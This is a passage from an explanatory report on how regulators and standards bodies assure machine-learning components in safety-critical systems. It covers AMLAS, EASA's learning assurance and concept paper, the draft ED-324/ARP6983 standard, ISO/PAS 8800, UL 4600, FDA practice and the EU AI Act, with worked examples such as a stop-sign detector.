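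| 5. Verification | Results of tests and proofs; a justification of the test data |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions; a check of the hardware and software that will run the model; integration test plan and results |

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a camera system that detects stop signs for a self-driving car in the UK.

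In stage 1, engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for example by comparing the car with a careful human driver. They then allow for how many signs the car will pass and how many camera frames will show each one. This gives three requirements. The component must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and have less than a 1% chance per frame of reporting a sign that isn't there. At ten frames a second, a 1% chance would still mean a false sign every ten seconds on average, so the software that controls the brakes must wait for several detections before braking.

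In stage 2, engineers translate these requirements into measures that machine-learning developers use. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines the share of signs found, the share of reports that are correct, and how well the reported box fits the sign. The score must hold across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

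The translated requirement can be weaker than the original. A detector that finds 90% of the signs and raises no false alarms can score 0.90, which satisfies the new requirement but not the original 95%. Stage 2 therefore includes a check of the translation, either by expert review or by simulating a car whose detector only just meets the new requirement.

Stage 3 covers the data, which must be relevant to the intended use, complete, accurate and balanced between classes. In the example, the images were taken in Germany with a different camera. The team removes signs that UK roads don't have, and argues that the cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. The conditions listed in stage 2 have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every viable one. One image of each would satisfy this requirement as written. The team finds too few images of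 heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

During stage 4, developers log each choice and the reason for it. In the example, they start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, because driving scenes are similar for both vehicles. They log that reason, but nobody examines the original network's training data, so the new detector could inherit a bad rule, as described earlier for fine-tuned models.

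People independent of the developers carry out stage 5, using data the developers haven't seen. They collect difficult but realistic cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. This is a good way to find faults, but somebody would have to reweight the results before using them to estimate the error rate on the road.

The verification team can add a formal proof. In an illustrative plot, simulated fog brings the score below 0.90 once its density passes 0.5 on a scale chosen for the test. The team can then argue that the car won't meet fog thicker than that in normal operation. The proof applies only to the images in the verification set and to fog that behaves like the simulation.

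In stage 6, engineers check that the model still works on the car's own computer. Converting the model to run there may make its weights less precise, so they repeat the verification tests on that hardware. They also monitor the component in service. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers had missed this hazard, and when use of the system revealed it, the team returned to the hazard analysis in stage 1.

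Hawkins and others have also applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, and researchers have used it for software that recommends sepsis treatment. Paterson and colleagues still list three open questions: how to define precise safety metrics for a model, how to justify the required properties of the data, and how to keep the evidence valid in service. An assessor using AMLAS therefore knows which judgements somebody had to make and where to find the reasons, but must still decide whether those reasons are good enough.

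### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA calls its own version learning assurance. It means planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with design going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) adds a second V for learning, which makes a W:

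1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those of the system.
2. They collect, prepare and check the data.
3. They plan the training, including the type of model and how to measure its performance.
4. They train the model and verify the result.
5. They convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft.
6. They verify this installed version and integrate it with the rest of the system.
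7. They independently verify the data and the learning process.
8. They check the whole system against its requirements.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the main objectives. For data, developers must define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and check the data against those definitions. EASA's MLEAP study found no method that can prove data complete in absolute terms, so developers have to argue that it is complete.

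Developers must also be able to trace each version of the model back through its training runs to the raw data. This partly replaces tracing from requirements to code. After an incident, an engineer can use the records to look for the cause, and an assessor can confirm that the installed model is the one the developers tested. But the records don't link any weight to a requirement, so engineers can't use them to find hidden functions, as they might by tracing conventional code.

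For generalisation, EASA asks for a quantified bound on performance with new inputs, based on a mix of testing and theory. Theoretical bounds are much too loose for most safety targets, so the bound will usually have to come from a held-out test. For robustness, developers must test the model with noise, small changes to its inputs and abnormal conditions. They must also show that converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behaviour.

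EASA limits where developers can use this substitute evidence. Aviation engineers give each component a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not initially accept learned components at level A or B, and will accept only supervised learning that finishes before the component enters service. Developers also cannot assign a learned component a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

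The limit makes sense given what testing can show. For large aeroplanes, regulators want the failures that correspond to level C to occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 300,000 failure-free hours, only three times the 100,000 hours that Rushby considered feasible. For catastrophic failures, it would take 30,000 times as many hours as Rushby considered feasible.

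EASA uses a separate scale for the role of the human. At Level 1, the AI assists people. At Level 2, it works with them and can act under their oversight. Level 3 covers advanced automation with little or no human involvement. The two scales measure different things, so a Level 1 system that gives a pilot bad advice just before landing could be more dangerous than a Level 3 system that sorts baggage.

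### The state of EASA's rules

EASA's guidance, currently Issue 02 of its concept paper (March 2024), is not yet binding. EASA describes the objectives as usable but not definitive, and warns that following them does not guarantee approval. Until formal rules exist, the agency agrees special conditions with each applicant.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act. They set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will write the general standards into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA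 had planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules). EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August and still lists the document as "Proposed Issue 3" on its consultation page.

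EASA wants the required evidence to depend on how much people rely on an AI system. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, it gives the example of AI tools used by approved organisations, such as manufacturers. A tool may need no approval of its own if somebody independently checks all of its output. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same reasoning when they rely on a monitor instead of the learned component.

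### The joint aviation standard

EASA and the FAA would prefer to rely on a common standard, as they do with DO-178C for conventional software. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing one, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard follows the same W-shaped process. It treats the learned model and the software that prepares its inputs and outputs as a single unit for assurance, and the process covers that unit's requirements, data, design, training and verification. Conventional standards apply to the software and hardware that run the unit.

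The first edition of the standard will cover only supervised learning that finishes before deployment, at assurance level C or below. Developers can't use it if hazard analysis gives a component a higher level. It would not cover the runway alignment network in the FAA study, which Paul and colleagues treated as level A, two levels above the limit.

Progress has been slow. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments to resolve, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the committee next meets on 7 December. Worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning should follow by the end of June 2027. Until the examples appear, developers will have to work out how much evidence satisfies each objective.

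### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in safety-related functions of road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as a detector missing a pedestrian because of unusual clothing. ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset somewhat like software. Engineers write requirements for it, design and build it, verify it, analyse how its gaps could cause harm, and maintain it after release. They then present the results in an assurance argument.

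UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a US standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of that case, and it includes long lists of topics that the developer must address or justify omitting. For a learned component, these include whether the training data are adequate. The developer must also choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the vehicle is in service. The standard sets no pass mark and no maximum failure rate, so two companies could both comply while setting themselves very different targets.

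### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts more weight on measured performance. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks manufacturers to explain where their training and test data came from, how they kept the two separate, how experts established the right answers, and how results differ between groups of patients.

An early example is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. The manufacturer ran a trial with 900 people at ten primary care sites. The software detected 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild disease, or 87.4%, and gave the right answer for 89.5% of those who did not. With 198 cases, the trial supports a detection rate of at least about 82%. The trial could establish that figure without a readable design because the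 target was modest and the patients and clinics were the kind for which the manufacturer intended the product.

To handle updates, US law also lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes to a model and the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The approval commits the manufacturer to producing new test results for each version rather than relying on the old ones.

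### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems, including safety components used to manage road traffic or supply electricity, to use datasets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Suppliers must also look for biases likely to affect people's health and safety. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows how EASA has compared its own ethics objectives with these requirements.

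Suppliers must explain in the technical documentation how they obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. This documentation is much more detailed than the summary that suppliers of general-purpose models must publish, but it goes to the authorities instead of the public. Suppliers must also test against measures and thresholds that they set in advance. The Act doesn't specify the thresholds, and suppliers of most listed systems assess their own compliance.

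The Act's requirements reach aircraft through EASA's own rules. For other systems, the requirements will apply later than planned, under an amendment that the EU Council finally approved in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

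### The regimes compared

| Regime | Missing artefact | Replacement | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Detailed specification | Measurable requirements for the model and data, within an assurance case | Any; hazard analysis sets the thresholds |
| EASA concept paper | Tracing from requirements to code | Tracing from the model to its data and training, plus evidence of generalisation and robustness | No level A or B at first |
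| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Low-level requirements and readable design | Verified datasets, documented model design and verified model | Level C and below |
| FAA, case by case | Meaningful coverage of the code by tests | Measured properties of the deployed model | Starting with level D |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification of what the vehicle must perceive | Requirements, checks and safety analysis for datasets | Safety-related vehicle functions |
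| UL 4600 | Complete requirements | Independently assessed safety case, with measurements in service | Autonomous vehicles |
| FDA | Readable algorithm | Performance on separate patient data | Depends on the device's risk class |
| EU AI Act | Conventional design records | Data governance, technical documentation and tests against preset thresholds | High-risk systems |

### Does following a process limit the failure rate?

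A team could produce every record in the table and still have a component that fails too often. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model's properties and measure them, including how closely its outputs match the expected ones, its expected error in use, the statistical confidence in that error figure, and how much a small change in the input affects the output. The data must also cover all valid input values. An engineer can check this for a few numerical measurements, but camera images raise all the coverage problems again.

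Supporters of process standards can argue that aviation regulators already use DO-178C to approve conventional software on evidence of its development process, and that this software has a good safety record. Some engineers see no need for a new approach. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford describes work at Collins Aerospace and argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network.

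The comparison with DO-178C is partly fair, but the process supports a different claim in each case. For conventional software, the claim is that it probably has no faults. A stop-sign detector's requirements let it miss the sign in 5% of frames, so the claim is instead that its error rate is below a limit. Only a test or a proof can establish that, and Ford's approach works only where testers can observe enough behaviour.

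SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds. Together, these statements mean that a model is correct if it is wrong no more often than the thresholds allow, so a detector that regularly makes mistakes may still count as correct.

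The records are still necessary, because an assessor can't interpret a test without them. A data log and an independent verification team could provide evidence that the labels on Xwing's 30,000 recorded approaches were right and that developers had not used the recordings to choose the model. For a modest target, good records and a large enough test can together support a sound argument. At level A the test would be too long to carry out, and the records can't replace it because they can't show that the model has no faults.

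Regulators also have no record yet of how well components developed under ED-324 perform in service. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently. Starting with low-criticality components lets regulators find out whether the process works while the consequences of failure are small.

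### What regulators have accepted so far

The FAA's first test case was a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins described the network and its operational design domain, the data and training, and the test results. The FAA then agreed in writing on how this kind of evidence could satisfy its rules for several types of equipment. The agreement does not certify a product, and the network still has to meet the full assurance requirements for level D.

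The chosen function avoided the hardest problem, which is having nothing to compare the network with. Engineers could compare it with an existing conventional algorithm, just as they could use the lookup tables for collision avoidance. The agreement is therefore little guide to how the FAA would judge a network that recognises objects in images.

PilotEye, a system from Daedalean and the avionics company Avidyne, is a harder case. It uses cameras to find other aircraft, sometimes from only a few pixels, and warns the pilot. The developers applied to the FAA and EASA for approval at level C. AIN (2025) reported that they expected approval by the end of 2025. AOPA, a US pilots' association, later reported that the technology had passed two of four audits and that the third was due to begin in summer 2025. Neither report records an approval.

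Medicine has far more approved products, and by January 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Manufacturers brought most of these to market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, which often requires no new clinical trial. An assessor therefore can't assume that an authorised device has evidence as direct as the IDx-DR trial.

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the federal government does not approve driving software before release. Some states require permits for driverless cars. A robotaxi in service in one of those states has met the state's conditions and its operator's own safety case, but no federal regulator has accepted its training data as evidence of safety.
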